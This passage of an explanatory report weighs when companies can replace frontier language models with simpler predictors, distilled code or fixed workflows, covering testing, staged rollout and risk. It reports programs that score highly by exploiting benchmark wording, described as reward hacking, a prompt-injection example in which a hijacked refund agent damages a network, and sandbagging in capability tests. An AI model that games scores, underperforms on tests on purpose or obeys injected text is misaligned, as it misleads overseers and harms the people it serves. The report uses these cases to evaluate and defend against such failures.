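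Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5 per cent and the mean was 85.7 per cent. The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. Six tasks with a strength below 50 per cent pull the mean down. In all six, the baseline had to work from raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or the coordinates of atoms, with no table of measurements. But baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so the form of the data doesn't fully explain the low results.

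Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no predictions, nearly always because of an ordinary programming error. The averages exclude these attempts. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6 per cent and doesn't change the median.

A baseline with a high strength can still have a much larger error than the published method. On a task that predicts the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error is 11.2 and the published method's is 0.25. A baseline with a strength of 95.5 per cent would have an error of about 0.75, nearly three times the published one. On the solubility task, where the two errors are 1.10 and 0.95, a baseline of the same strength would have an error less than 1 per cent above the published one. A company that wants to replace a system should therefore set its non-inferiority margin on the score itself.

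The set-up can cause a low strength. In a separate experiment, Ellington and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the full text of the finger-force paper but left out the task's instructions, which ask for a separate predictor for each person and direction of movement. The strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15.

### How much the baselines prove

Many of the baselines weren't very simple, and the prompt didn't require them to be. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The study is good evidence that a model trained in half an hour on an ordinary processor can perform well, but weaker evidence about simple formulas.

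In at least 23 of the tasks, the agent could also see the score it had to match, because the documentation stated it. This probably made little difference, since each attempt allowed only one run and the score contained no information about the test answers. Claude Opus 5 may have seen some of the papers or data sets during training, which is harder to rule out. The researchers used the published scores and didn't rerun the deep-learning methods, so some of the 12 ties and wins may come from differences in how the two sides split or processed the data.

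The comparison is between simple predictors and specialised scientific networks, not frontier language models. A simple predictor that matches such a network on a table of measurements might still do much worse than a language model at telling a billing complaint from a refund request. A support desk would have to compare the two on its own messages.

Simple predictors also need labelled data, which a language model often doesn't need. On a smaller set of nine tasks, the median strength was 0.83 with all the training data and a summary of the paper, 0.62 with a tenth of the data, and 0.17 with none. With so few tasks, the drop from 0.83 to 0.62 could be chance. If the support desk opens a new queue, it could use a language model to sort messages for the first few months, then fit a simple predictor once staff have checked enough of them.

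### Classical algorithms against language models

In *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly compared language models with classical methods on numerical optimisation, which means finding the input that gives a function its best value. Each language model received the points tried so far and their values, and suggested new points. The classical methods included CMA-ES, which draws a cloud of random points, then moves and reshapes the cloud towards the best ones.

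On functions of 10 variables, CMA-ES had a relative improvement score above 0.98. GPT-5-mini scored 0.896 with 2 variables but only 0.516 with 10, and the language models tended to stop improving early. GPT-5-mini is a small model, so a frontier model might do better. But a frontier model with access to a computer could run CMA-ES, which is free and takes a few lines of code.

Language models are more useful when they write the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also report results from CO-Bench, a set of problems such as scheduling and packing, where a score of 1 matches the best known solution. A well-tuned classical solver averaged 0.797, while programs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.651. FunSearch, in which a model writes many programs and keeps improving the ones that test best, reached 0.842.

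These programs mostly recombined known techniques and returned a valid solution less often than the classical solver. A delivery company might prefer slightly longer routes to a schedule that sometimes breaks the rules on drivers' hours.

### Turning a model's answers into code

For steps where a team has a log of the model's answers, Kumar and colleagues, who also compared fixed workflows with agents, use a method called code distillation. It produces a program instead of a smaller model, and it works on one step at a time:

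1. Collect the step's inputs and outputs from earlier runs, if possible only from runs that ended in a correct answer.
2. Ask a strong coding model to write several candidate functions.
3. Run every candidate on the collected cases and keep the most accurate.
4. Show the coding model the cases that this function got wrong, ask for new candidates, and repeat for several rounds.
5. Test the result on held-out cases, and use it only if it rarely gives a wrong answer.

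The function may abstain, in which case the workflow calls the language model as before. At the support desk, a function might look for the word "order" followed by eight digits and abstain if it finds no such number or two of them. Abstaining adds one model call, but the workflow can't recover from a wrong number because it has no way to detect the error. The last step therefore counts wrong answers and not abstentions. This is a kind of escalation in which the program's rules, rather than a confidence score, determine which cases go to the model.

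Kumar and colleagues applied the method to hand-built workflows for 13 benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the code. Twelve steps across 7 of the benchmarks passed the checks, so those steps did not need a language model once the code had been written.

The researchers also applied code distillation to whole tasks. For these tasks, the program could call the existing tools, or pass the case to a language model if it abstained. The table compares the results with those of the hand-built workflows. Most scores are the share of correct answers, and costs are for 100 cases.

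| Task | Hand-built workflow | Cost | Distilled program | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.21 | $0.37 | 0.97 | $0 |
| Basketball contract rules | 0.61 | $1.49 | 1.00 | $0 |
| Planning meetings | 0.37 | $0.57 | 0.27 | $0.68 |
| Murder mysteries | 0.68 | $0.47 | 0.64 | $0.73 |
| Tracking moved objects | 0.58 | $0.34 | 0.61 | $0.88 |
| Assigning people to teams | 0.61 | $0.28 | 0.67 | $0.47 |
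| Medical formulas | 0.81 | $0.15 | 0.70 | $0.25 |
| Medical scoring rules | 0.50 | $0.27 | 0.50 | $0.38 |

On two of the eight tasks, the program needed no model calls and was far more accurate than the workflow it replaced. On the other six, it cost more than the original workflow. With a different set of tools, the method also found a program for one of those six, planning meetings, that made no model calls and got every case right, so three of the eight tasks needed no language model at run time.

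### Did the programs solve the task?

Kumar and colleagues call the three results a form of "reward hacking", meaning getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The programs didn't use the tools the researchers had built for them. They picked out the facts with text patterns and then searched for an answer, sometimes in hundreds of steps. Most of the programs still worked on new cases. The researchers' explanation is that many benchmark problems are hard for language models but not hard to compute.

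In trip planning, for example, a request lists some cities, the number of days in each and the available flights, and the program has to find an order of cities that fits. Trying the possible orders works well, and better than asking a language model to reason about it. Extracting these facts from the request is less reliable. A text pattern can find them in the benchmark's requests, which follow a standard wording, but it might fail on a request that a customer typed in a hurry.

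The perfect score on basketball contracts comes from a test set of only 46 cases, so the true error rate could be as high as 6 per cent. Another learned workflow for the same task, which made almost no model calls, scored only 0.26. Someone would have to read the successful program to see whether it applies the contract rules or relies on a pattern in how the benchmark's questions were written.

The programs did not replace the model on the three tasks whose facts come in a story, including the murder mysteries. This fits the idea that the reading is harder to do in code than the reasoning.

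Whether a regular wording counts as a loophole depends on the inputs the program will receive. If customers request refunds through a web form, every request will have the same layout, and the program can safely rely on it. If they write emails, the company should test the program on a few dozen cases that have been reworded without changing the right answers. A program that gives wrong answers to these cases, rather than answering correctly or abstaining, relies too heavily on the wording of its original examples.

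### Finding calls that code could take over

Repeating a language model call on the same input is a cheap way to look for steps that conventional code might replace. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AUTO*, ran agents based on GPT-5.4-mini at least twice on every input and compared the outputs. Of 560 recorded steps, 87.1 per cent gave exactly the same output each time. Outputs were always identical for sorting support tickets, extracting fields and choosing a route under a written policy. They were identical in 92.5 per cent of cases for priority ratings and 17.5 per cent for free-text summaries.

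Stable answers are not necessarily correct, and a short program can't always compute them. Answers for field extraction were perfectly stable, but Jaber and Jaber's system never found a program for the task. One of its search methods couldn't build the structured output the task required. Another used a language model to propose programs, and the model produced one that returned the same answer for every input. The system rejected that program after running it on a recorded case with a different answer.

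For ticket sorting, the system did find a program that agreed with the agent on all 40 recorded tickets. But the system had learned from those same tickets, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the program would sort new ones.

### Workflows built from repeated agent runs

An agent that handles the same kind of request every day works out the same procedure each time. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had a model read records of an agent's successful runs and write a workflow from them. The tasks were everyday ones, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others.

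Each step in the workflow is one of three kinds. An "execute" step runs ordinary code. A "decide" step asks a model to choose from a list of options, and the program rejects any answer that isn't on the list. A "generate" step lets a model write freely, for the parts that nothing simpler can do. One of the three task families needed only "execute" steps, and the other two needed a few decisions per run.

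On new requests of the same kinds, the workflows succeeded every time, at one ninety-eighth of the agent's cost and 76 times its speed. Writing a workflow took three to five minutes. The number of runs needed to recover the cost of writing it is

$$K = \frac{C_{\text{design}}}{C_{\text{agent}} - C_{\text{run}}}$$

where $C_{\text{design}}$ is the cost of writing the workflow, $C_{\text{agent}}$ is the cost of one agent run and $C_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of one workflow run. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that $K$ was between 31 and 50. A support desk with a hundred similar refunds a day would recover the cost within hours, but for a report that someone runs once a month it would take about three or four years.

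Some published savings are much larger because they assume that an agent would use a very large number of tokens. Parmar (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Execution*, had an agent write a workflow that updates the inventory of a large computing cluster. The workflow has 67 steps and makes more than 2,000 tool calls in about 42 seconds, without using a model. By Parmar's calculation, it saves over 99 per cent of the tokens and makes up for those spent writing it in 0.04 of a run. But the agent's token use is an estimate that assumes it would think about each of some 2,000 calls separately, when a competent agent would write a loop.

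### Eight months at Microsoft

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes the same idea in a live system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. A new kind of incident goes to an agent, which can read freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. If the agent succeeds, the system saves its steps as a template. As successful runs accumulate, the system replaces more of the model's decisions with fixed rules. At launch, agents handled essentially every incident. The table shows the position after eight months.

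| Kind of workflow | What the model does | Tokens per run | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses the steps, within limits | 10,000–50,000 | about 25% |
| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies at set steps | 1,000–5,000 | about 30% |
| Deterministic | Nothing | 0 | about 45% |

The cost per incident fell by more than 70 per cent while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on the agents fell by about 40 per cent. Malik acknowledges that these figures come from one organisation without a controlled comparison. Cheaper models or better prompts could account for part of the saving.

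To become a hybrid, a workflow needs at least 10 successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90 per cent of them and no safety violations. To become deterministic, it needs at least 50 successful hybrid runs and 99 per cent consistency in the model's classifications. It also has to pass its tests without the model, and a person has to review the logic.

These thresholds are fairly low. Even if all 10 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, and after 50 successes it could still be about 6 per cent. Human review and later monitoring therefore have to catch many failures. The number of runs also gives no information about kinds of incident that haven't come up yet.

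### When a workflow breaks

One of Microsoft's deterministic workflows failed because a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and the code could no longer read it. The system automatically moved the workflow back to the hybrid stage, where a language model could interpret the new format, and made it deterministic again after a series of clean runs. PreAct, a system for operating programs on a screen that García-Carrasco and colleagues describe, has a similar safeguard. It replays a saved procedure 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent can run it, and returns control to the agent if the screen doesn't look as expected.

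Both safeguards work only if the failure is visible. If the firmware update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have kept running with the wrong values.

Jaber and Jaber sent 300 support tickets, whose mix changed three times, to a system that started with an agent and wrote a sorting program as it went. A guard compared the wording of each ticket with earlier ones and sent unfamiliar tickets to the agent. The program handled 253 tickets. The whole run cost 0.3 cents, compared with an estimated 1.8 cents for using the agent throughout.

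The system agreed with the agent on 96.9 per cent of tickets it had seen before. But when the guard was too loose, 48.9 per cent of the program's answers were wrong, with no warning. The guard checked only the words in a ticket, and a ticket about a new problem can use familiar words.

How a workflow handles an error can also hide a failure. Parmar's engine can stop at the first failed step, retry it, or skip it and carry on. Skipping is fine for an inventory that another run will update in an hour. In a refund workflow, the engine could send the money without recording the payment, and the customer could get a second refund the following week.

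A support desk that replaces a model with code should keep sending a small random sample of cases to the model or a clerk and compare their answers with the program's. The sample should include cases the program handled without reporting an error.

### Using the frontier model once

These systems use a capable model mostly while the program is being built, and the finished program makes few or no model calls. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) takes this furthest, because its result doesn't need a computer. A language model proposes medical rules, and ordinary code tests them on patient data, discards weak or redundant ones and combines the rest into a short checklist.

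One of their checklists estimates the risk of death for people with cystic fibrosis. It gives one point for each of the following:

- lung function at least 15 per cent below the patient's best in five years
- lung function at or below 50 per cent of the predicted value
- lung function at or below 30 per cent of the predicted value
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

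Two points mean high risk. Across eight prediction tasks, checklists like this one did better than those from earlier automatic methods and about as well as more flexible statistical models. The tests did not include a frontier model that reads the patient's record directly, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using the checklist.

A doctor can check this program by reading it. A patient whose lung function is 28 per cent of the predicted value gets two points from the second and third lines alone, and a doctor who thinks that is wrong can say so before anyone uses the checklist. Parmar's inventory workflow is about 700 lines long, and some of the programs in Kumar and colleagues' study run to hundreds of steps. These are readable in principle, but a busy reviewer may only skim them, so it makes sense to ask the model for the shortest program that passes the tests,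 even if a longer one scores slightly higher.

The reviewer should look first for values that are fixed in the program but should vary. If every refund in the log was in pounds, the program may have "pounds" written into it. FlashScript, another system that García-Carrasco and colleagues describe, turns a successful run into a program. Its programs worked much less well on new cases when the model was given only the run, without the general form of the request.

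TraceCompiler, a third such system, does not write a program if the records don't determine when an irreversible action should happen. A reviewer can also list everything such a program can do, which is impossible with an agent that plans as it goes. In the web programs of *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), a malicious page can cause a model call to misclassify a review, but it can't add a new action to the program.

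The tests need review as well. Malik's system generates them from the same successful agent runs that the program is based on. If the agent always missed the same exception to the refund policy, the program will miss it too, and the tests will still pass. The company needs to test the program on some new cases, with answers from people who know the policy.

According to Kumar and colleagues, writing whole workflows requires a strong coding model. The company may therefore need such a model again when a supplier changes a format, as with distillation. Each rewritten program needs its own tests and review, even if the change looks small.

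## How organisations choose, switch and re-test in live use

Few companies find out whether their agents need all the capability and autonomy they have. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, asking what they had deployed and what they had compared it with. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 described a system in production or on trial.

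### What companies had deployed

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the system followed a sequence of tasks that developers had set in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, although the model works on its own within each step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with strict automatic checks. In the survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. These percentages come from only 60 answers.

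The typical system had little autonomy but used a powerful model. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, and ten named a Claude or GPT model that was among the best available at the time. Teams said the cost of running such a model was negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved.

The survey is good evidence that agents with little autonomy can be useful, because people were using the agents it covered. It is much weaker evidence of how much autonomy or capability the tasks needed. Teams limited the number of steps mainly to keep their systems reliable, so a low limit may reflect the weaknesses of 2025 models rather than the simplicity of the work. The use of strong models doesn't show that the tasks needed them either, since a team that considers the cost negligible has little reason to try a weaker one.

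In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39 per cent of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or a person doing the job. Another 26 per cent said that no meaningful baseline existed. Among those who had evaluated alternatives, 83 per cent preferred the agent, but the question went to people with deployed agents, so the sample would exclude a team that tried an agent and went back to ordinary software. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts and events about agents, and they present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

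### Advice from the companies that sell the models

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to start with simple systems before giving AI more autonomy. Anthropic says one well-prepared model call with retrieved documents and worked examples is usually enough, and advises adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves agents for work that ordinary automation handles badly: decisions with many exceptions, rules too complicated to maintain, and tasks that depend on reading free text. For anything else, "a deterministic solution may suffice".

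In Kumar and colleagues' test on retail customer service, a fixed workflow came within 4 points of an agent. This suggests that approving refunds may not need an agent, although OpenAI gives it as an example of a job for one.

Most advice on choosing a model is instead to start with a highly capable one and then consider smaller ones. OpenAI suggests building a prototype with the most capable model at every step, measuring its performance, and then trying smaller models to see if the results are still acceptable. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a newer course for developers, recommends always starting with a flagship model such as GPT-6 Astra and trying a smaller one if the use is simple and needs fast answers.

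Anthropic's *Choosing the right model* says a developer can either start with Claude Haiku 5.5 and upgrade only to fix a specific gap, or start with the much stronger Opus 5.5 and work down. But it also says that most workloads start with Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *Claude models explained* makes the most intelligent generally available model the default.

Anthropic gives two reasons for this default. The first is that failures are easier to diagnose. If a small model gets a message wrong, the cause could be the model, the prompt or a broken tool. If the strongest model gets it wrong too, the set-up is more likely to be at fault. This is a good reason, and it fits the cases where small models failed because of a parser or a badly named field.

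The other reason is that a stronger model can cost less per task, because it needs fewer turns and less thinking. A model that costs five times as much per token is cheaper if it needs only a sixth of the tokens. That could easily happen in a long coding job, but not at the support desk, where every model writes one queue name. Anthropic's curves illustrating the trade-off are not based on benchmark data, so a company has to measure its own cost per completed task.

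When a team starts with the strongest model, trying a smaller one becomes optional once the prototype works, and a team without a cost problem may never do it. By then the team has tuned its prompts for the large model, which can make a small one look worse than it is. A sensible compromise is to develop with the strongest model on recorded messages, with no access to live tools, and to deploy the weakest system that passes the test.

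Both companies also offer ways to save money that, like escalation, keep the most capable model in the system. Developers can lower a Claude model's effort setting, which Anthropic calls "often a better lever than switching models". They can also have a cheaper model do most of the work and consult a stronger one. Anthropic reports that, on a set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10 per cent of Fable 5's score at 63 per cent of the price.

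### Official requirements to show a need

A few official documents call for a demonstration of need, though mainly for environmental reasons. The most explicit is a 2024 specification from the French standards body AFNOR, written with Ecolab, an innovation laboratory in the French environment ministry. Its English summary, Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), counts a service as frugal only if its need for AI "has been demonstrated" by showing that no option using less energy would do the same job. The service must also follow good practices and aim to stay within the planet's ecological limits.

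AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale* distinguishes frugality from efficiency. Efficiency means reaching a fixed level of performance with as few resources as possible, whereas frugality means accepting performance that is good enough, even if it is lower. Frugality is close to setting a non-inferiority margin, except that an organisation may also question whether it needs a target such as 95 per cent accuracy.

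The specification also has a formula for the yearly environmental cost of an AI system:

$$ax + b + cy$$

Here $a$ is the cost of one request, $x$ is the number of requests in a year, $b$ is the cost of training and other fixed costs, $c$ is the cost of one retraining and $y$ is the number of retrainings. A small model that a company trains itself has a low $a$ but adds its own $b$ and $c$. Suppose the support desk's classifier saves 0.3 watt-hours per message, takes 50 kilowatt-hours to train and needs another 10 each month to retrain. At 3,000 messages a day, it saves about 330 kilowatt-hours a year on messages, more than the 170 it uses for training and retraining. At 1,000 messages a day, it saves only about 110 kilowatt-hours, which is less than it uses.

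The foreword states that the specification is not law and that nobody may present it as a French standard. Under the specification, a supplier that wants to call its service frugal has to publish an environmental assessment, the practices it followed and a list of possible side effects. It doesn't have to get an outside review of the assessment, but it has to disclose whether there was one. It also doesn't have to publish the demonstration of need as a separate item, and the specification sets no test or pass mark for it.

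The requirement could still gain some force through contracts, because AFNOR intends the document partly as a basis for environmental criteria in public purchasing. Ecolab's *Digital ecological footprint* also reports preliminary work on a European guide, although that work covers measuring environmental impact. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI* is a voluntary list of practices that organisations can adapt for their own charters. One of its aims is "questioning the need for AI above all".

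The British equivalent is milder. The Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) introduced ten principles that civil servants "should follow". The sixth is to use the right tool for the job, which the UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* expand to "Select the most appropriate technology or model for your needs". Staff should also consider whether simpler or more traditional technology could solve the problem more easily.

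A civil servant can satisfy the sixth principle just by thinking about it. It doesn't require a comparison or a record of one, and the word "should" makes it guidance. The tenth principle, as listed by the technology news site DIGIT, is to have the right assurance in place, which leaves the checking largely to the organisations themselves. A department that took the sixth principle seriously could ask for results from one simpler system before approving an agent.

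### Qualifying a system together with its reviewers

In most deployed systems, people check some of the work, so a company needs to know how well the people and the software perform together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for assessing this, called READY. Its target is absolute, so a company can use it to approve a substitute without running the frontier model for comparison.

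Their example is an audit of hospital records. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also gives its confidence in the answer. If the confidence is at or above a threshold $\tau$, the system accepts the answer, and otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

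$$R(\tau) = c(\tau)\,a(\tau) + \left(1-c(\tau)\right)a_h(\tau)$$

where $c$ is the share of answers the system accepts, $a$ is the accuracy of those answers and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

The team uses development cases to find the threshold that reaches the target at the lowest cost. It then freezes the threshold and runs the system on held-out cases. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability is at or above the target. If it fails, the team may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

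Chatrath and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. To qualify at a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5 probably needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

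A cheaper model can cost more overall if it sends more cases to review, and comparing accuracy alone would not reveal this. If a substitute saves 30 cents per case but sends an extra 9.6 per cent of cases to a reviewer who costs $5 per review, the extra reviews add an average of 48 cents per case.

The case study's target of 76 per cent allows almost a quarter of the answers to be wrong, which is a low standard for a hospital. The results also depend on an assumption about how often the reviewers are right, but reviewed cases are likely to be harder than average, and a tired clinician may simply agree with the agent.

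READY deals with this partly by reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify. Suppose the support desk's classifier sorts 80 per cent of messages itself and gets 97 per cent of those right, and the target is 95 per cent correct overall. Ignoring sampling error, the clerks have to sort at least 87 per cent of the remaining messages correctly, and the company can test whether they do.

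### Running the substitute in parallel

Held-out cases come from the past, so before the support desk relies on its classifier, it can also test the classifier on live messages. It does this by running the classifier in parallel with the frontier model, which is often called a shadow run. The classifier receives a copy of every message and the company records its answers, but only the frontier model's answers decide where messages go, so a bad answer from the classifier harms nobody.

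The length of a parallel run depends more on the variety of cases than on their number. At 3,000 messages a day, the company would need less than half a day to collect 1,235 cases, enough for the 3-point margin in the earlier example. But a half-day sample from a Monday would include no weekend messages and only about a dozen fraud reports. Collecting 300 fraud reports takes about ten days, and a run of a few weeks would also include a billing date.

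If the substitute can act, the company has to replace the substitute's tools with copies that record requests without carrying them out. Otherwise both systems would send the customer a refund. Testing this way works well for a single decision but badly for a conversation. If the frontier model asks for a photograph when the substitute would have asked for the order number, the customer's next message answers the frontier model's question. READY makes a similar distinction. A team can try different thresholds on saved runs if the review comes after the agent has finished, but if a person steps in halfway, everything after that point changes and the team has to run or simulate the process again.

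### Releasing it in stages

Next, the substitute handles a small share of real cases, chosen at random. The support desk might start with 5 per cent of customers, then move to 25, 50 and 100. Choosing by customer, not by message, keeps each person's messages on the same system. The first stage covers about 150 messages a day. If the classifier were 10 percentage points less accurate than the frontier model, about 15 more messages a day would go to the wrong queue, compared with 300 after a full switch.

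A small stage limits both the harm and what the company can learn. The two systems now handle different messages, so the company loses the sensitivity of a paired comparison. After one day at 5 per cent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.3 points, and after ten days it is about 0.7. In a one-day trial, the company can therefore detect only a large drop in accuracy. But it can quickly find problems that a parallel run would miss, such as clerks being unable to open messages in the new format. In the home-automation trial, likewise, a person had to check what actually happened in the building.

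The company should write its stopping rules before the release. If it expects the classifier to misfile 7 per cent of messages, it will see about 10 or 11 errors in a day of 150 messages. A rule to stop at 20 errors would give a false alarm less than once in a hundred days. If the error rate doubled to 14 per cent, the rule would catch it on the first day about 60 per cent of the time. Missed fraud reports need a much lower limit, perhaps just one, followed by a pause until someone has found the cause.

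A company can check a substitute for harm every day, but it should set in advance when it will judge success, and use the daily checks only to stop if there is harm. If it ran a separate test for success at the 5 per cent level on each of 20 days, a substitute exactly at the margin would have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once by chance.

Rollback means returning to the earlier system. The company needs to keep the old model, prompt and settings together, make it possible to restore them with one switch, and test that switch before it is needed. Rollback affects only future cases and can't recall a refund that has already been sent, so a substitute that moves money should at first handle only small amounts or need a clerk's approval.

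The old system is also not always the safest fallback. If the company replaced an agent because it had too much access, going back to it restores that access. Sending messages to clerks for a few hours is slower but avoids the problem. The company should also set a date for withdrawing the old agent's permissions, or the stronger system will stay connected while the company pays for the simpler one.

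### When to test again

The table lists changes that should trigger a new test of a substitute that has already passed.

| What changes | Example at the support desk | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The company starts selling in Spain | The classifier on Spanish messages |
| Model | A provider withdraws the current version | Every call site that uses the model |
| Use | A manager starts using the queue labels to set priorities | The new use, with its own score and margin |
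| Reviewers | New clerks take over the escalated messages | How often they sort them correctly |
| Alternatives | A better small model comes out | Any call site where small models failed before |

An updated model needs a new test even if it is better in general. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become tied to the behaviour of one model, and that a newer model can break a working agent. For this reason, some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

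Routine sampling is a useful supplement, but it is slow to detect small changes. If a clerk marks 100 randomly chosen messages a week, the standard error of the weekly accuracy is about 2.6 points, so a 2-point drop would be hard to see for months. Changes in the share of messages that go to each queue, or that the classifier escalates, show up much sooner and take no extra work to track. Some of the interviewed teams combined the two approaches. A language model scored each answer, experts reviewed the doubtful ones, and the teams also checked a random sample of the confident ones.

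AFNOR's specification has a similar rule for frugal services. The project team records the conditions under which its choice makes sense and monitors them in use. If a condition no longer holds, or people start using the service in an unexpected way, the team has to reassess it and may have to shut it down. The specification also recommends repeating the environmental assessment at least once a year, because the technology changes quickly.

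Each new test needs fresh cases. A live system produces them every day, so the main cost is having someone mark them.

### Who gains from switching

Whether a switch saves money depends mainly on volume. Suppose a frontier model costs half a cent per message. At 3,000 messages a day, that is about $5,500 a year, and a month of an engineer's time to build, test and release a substitute would probably cost more. At the 5.3 million chats a month that Verint handles, the same price comes to $318,000 a year, and the month of engineering would cost little by comparison.

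Companies with less traffic may therefore keep a frontier model for a task that doesn't need it. This makes sense on purely financial grounds, but those grounds leave out any reduction in risk from switching to a less capable model. In the survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they had built their agent to increase productivity, and 12 per cent mentioned reducing risk.

Speed is a weaker incentive than one might expect, because two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. They often did work that would have taken a person much longer. Three of the four interviewed teams with strict time limits had trained a model for their own use.

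Maintenance is a reason not to train your own model. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied, and teams complained that a model they had trained themselves needed expensive retraining whenever the underlying version changed. A prompt is easier to move to a new model, though it may also need changes.

Open-weight models avoid part of this problem because the company keeps its own copy, which no provider can alter or withdraw. Only three of the 20 teams used one, either because they had so much work that a hosted model would have been too expensive or because rules barred them from sending sensitive data to an outside company. One team trained an open model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on graphics processors the company already owned.

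Those interviews ended in November 2025, and the share is probably higher now because open-weight models have become good enough for more of the work. In AgentFloor, for instance, one open-weight model matched GPT-5 overall. A company that downloads a model takes over jobs its provider used to do, such as keeping the servers running and checking the model's security.

Responsibility for mistakes can also discourage a switch. If the frontier model misfiles a fraud report, the manager can point out that it was the best model available, but if the classifier misses the same report a week after the switch, the manager who approved it has to justify that decision. A written margin, the results of the parallel run and the old system's missed-fraud rate would make the decision much easier to justify.

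## What a less capable model does to risk

A company that chooses a weaker model to reduce risk has to consider both how often the system will go wrong and how much damage it will do each time. Over a year, the expected harm is

$$H = \sum_k n_k\,p_k\,d_k$$

where $k$ runs over the kinds of failure, including misuse, $n_k$ is the number of occasions on which that failure could happen, $p_k$ is the chance that it does, and $d_k$ is the average damage. A weaker model tends to lower $d$, because it can do less once something has gone wrong. It may also raise $p$, because it makes more mistakes and is often easier to trick.

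Suppose the support desk has an agent that handles refunds and can reach the company's internal network, and 1,000 messages a year contain prompt injections. A frontier model follows 1 in 100 of them and a small model follows 1 in 20. A hijacked frontier model finds weaknesses in other systems on the network and does $20,000 of damage on average, while a hijacked small model gets no further than the refund tool and does $1,000. The last row of the table is for an agent cut off from the network, where a hijacked model of either kind does $1,000 of damage.

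| | Frontier model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 50 |
| Yearly harm with network access | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly harm with refunds only | $10,000 | $50,000 |

With network access, the small model lets through five times as many attacks but does a twentieth of the damage in each, so it is the safer choice. Without network access, the frontier model is safer. For any one kind of failure, replacing frontier model $F$ with small model $S$ reduces the harm if

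$$\frac{d_F}{d_S} > \frac{p_S}{p_F}$$

Ordinary mistakes also add to the cost. If the small model mishandles 2 more messages in every 100, and each takes a dollar's worth of a clerk's time to fix, that adds about $22,000 a year at 3,000 messages a day. This doesn't change either result here, but it could if the attacks were rarer.

### Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

The best case for a weaker model is that it can't do the worst damage at all. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on a template for such arguments about hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* has roughly four steps:

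1. Divide the overall risk into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps someone without expert skills find and exploit a weakness in critical national infrastructure.
2. Argue that only the easiest scenarios need testing, since a model that can't manage those very probably can't manage harder ones.
3. Choose practice tasks to stand in for the scenarios, usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text.
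4. Test the model on these tasks, and explain why the tests are good enough. The explanation should include evidence that the testers got the model's best performance and that it wasn't deliberately doing badly, which is known as sandbagging.

A small language model that drafts replies needs these tests, but a classifier that can only return one of four queue names hardly does, because no message can make it write an attack.

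It is harder to prove that a model can't do something than to prove that a less capable model can do a task, which takes only one working example. A claim of inability has to show that nobody can get the model to do it, and one success refutes the claim. If testers prompt a dangerous model poorly, they can miss what it is able to do, and the company can accept it as safe.

The institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the level that would count as dangerous. More capable models need further arguments, for example about safeguards against misuse. The inability argument is therefore stronger for small models, as long as they score far below that level. But it covers only damage that takes skill, and a model far too weak to break into a network can still send a refund to the wrong customer.

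### How much dangerous ability differs between models

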